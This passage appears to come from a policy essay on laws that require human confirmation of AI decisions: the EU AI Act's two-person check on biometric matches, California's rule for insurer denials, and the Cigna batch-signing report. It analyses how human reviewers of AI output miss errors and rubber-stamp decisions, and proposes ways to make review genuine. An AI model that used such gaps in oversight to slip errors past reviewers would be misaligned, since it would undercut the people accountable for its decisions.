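### Laws that require a person to confirm

Article 14(5) of the EU's AI Act requires an unusually strict human check on remote biometric identification, such as software that matches faces in a crowd with a list of wanted people. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone it to December 2, 2027. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the need for a second person in policing,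 migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can do the most harm, if they consider the requirement disproportionate.

Two checkers catch more errors than one, but fewer than they would if they erred independently. Physicians in Chanda's study resisted 65 percent of the AI's errors. If two such physicians erred independently, at least one would resist 87 percent. But suppose every physician is equally likely to be convinced by the errors with convincing citations. Then at least one of the two would resist 57 percent of those errors and nearly all of the others, or 79 percent overall. Two officers looking at the same blurred photograph could likewise easily make the same mistake. The word "separately" in the Act helps only if the second officer doesn't know what the first decided.

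Under a California law in force since January 2025, a health insurer's AI may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. A licensed physician or another qualified professional must make that decision, and must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's own history. The law doesn't require the same human decision before an approval. It therefore reduces access to care much less than an in-person rule does, because patients can be approved without waiting for a human.

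People can give a required signature with almost no review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the diagnosis with a list of tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the mismatches in batches without opening the patients' files. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up payment for common, inexpensive tests. The software was far simpler than today's AI, but the person's role in approving its output would be the same. Hossain's volunteers spent 16 seconds on the shortest prompt and still let through most of the unsafe actions.

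California's law now specifies what the doctor has to consider, which makes a 1.2-second denial hard to defend. But neither that law nor Article 14(5) requires anyone to measure how many errors the reviewers catch.

### Whether a weak check is still useful

Defenders of human sign-off can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. A signature identifies someone who must answer for the decision, and a doctor who could lose a licence has a reason to refuse blatant misuse. The Done Global case partly supports this. Prescribers' signatures failed to protect patients for years, but they helped prosecutors show what David Brody had done. The experiments can't test this deterrence, because participants risked nothing by approving a bad request. Real reviewers may be more careful, but they are also likely to be more tired and to see far fewer errors.

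Holding the person who signs responsible is of limited use if they have no real chance to find the mistake. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. Punishing a physician who approved a renewal proposed by an AI from an incomplete file wouldn't make the next reviewer better informed. The signature can also protect the company, since a doctor's name on a denial suggests that a doctor reviewed the case.

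There are less burdensome ways to make someone answerable. Utah, for example, names a physician as the prescriber for everything that Nolla's AI prescribes. If a confirmation rule only makes someone answerable, patients shouldn't have to wait for a signature on every case.

Deterrence also depends on reviewers believing that somebody will notice careless work. The public learned of Cigna's 1.2-second average review time only because reporters obtained the company's own documents. If insurers had to publish review times and the results of planted test cases, regulators could see which reviews were genuine without waiting for a leak.
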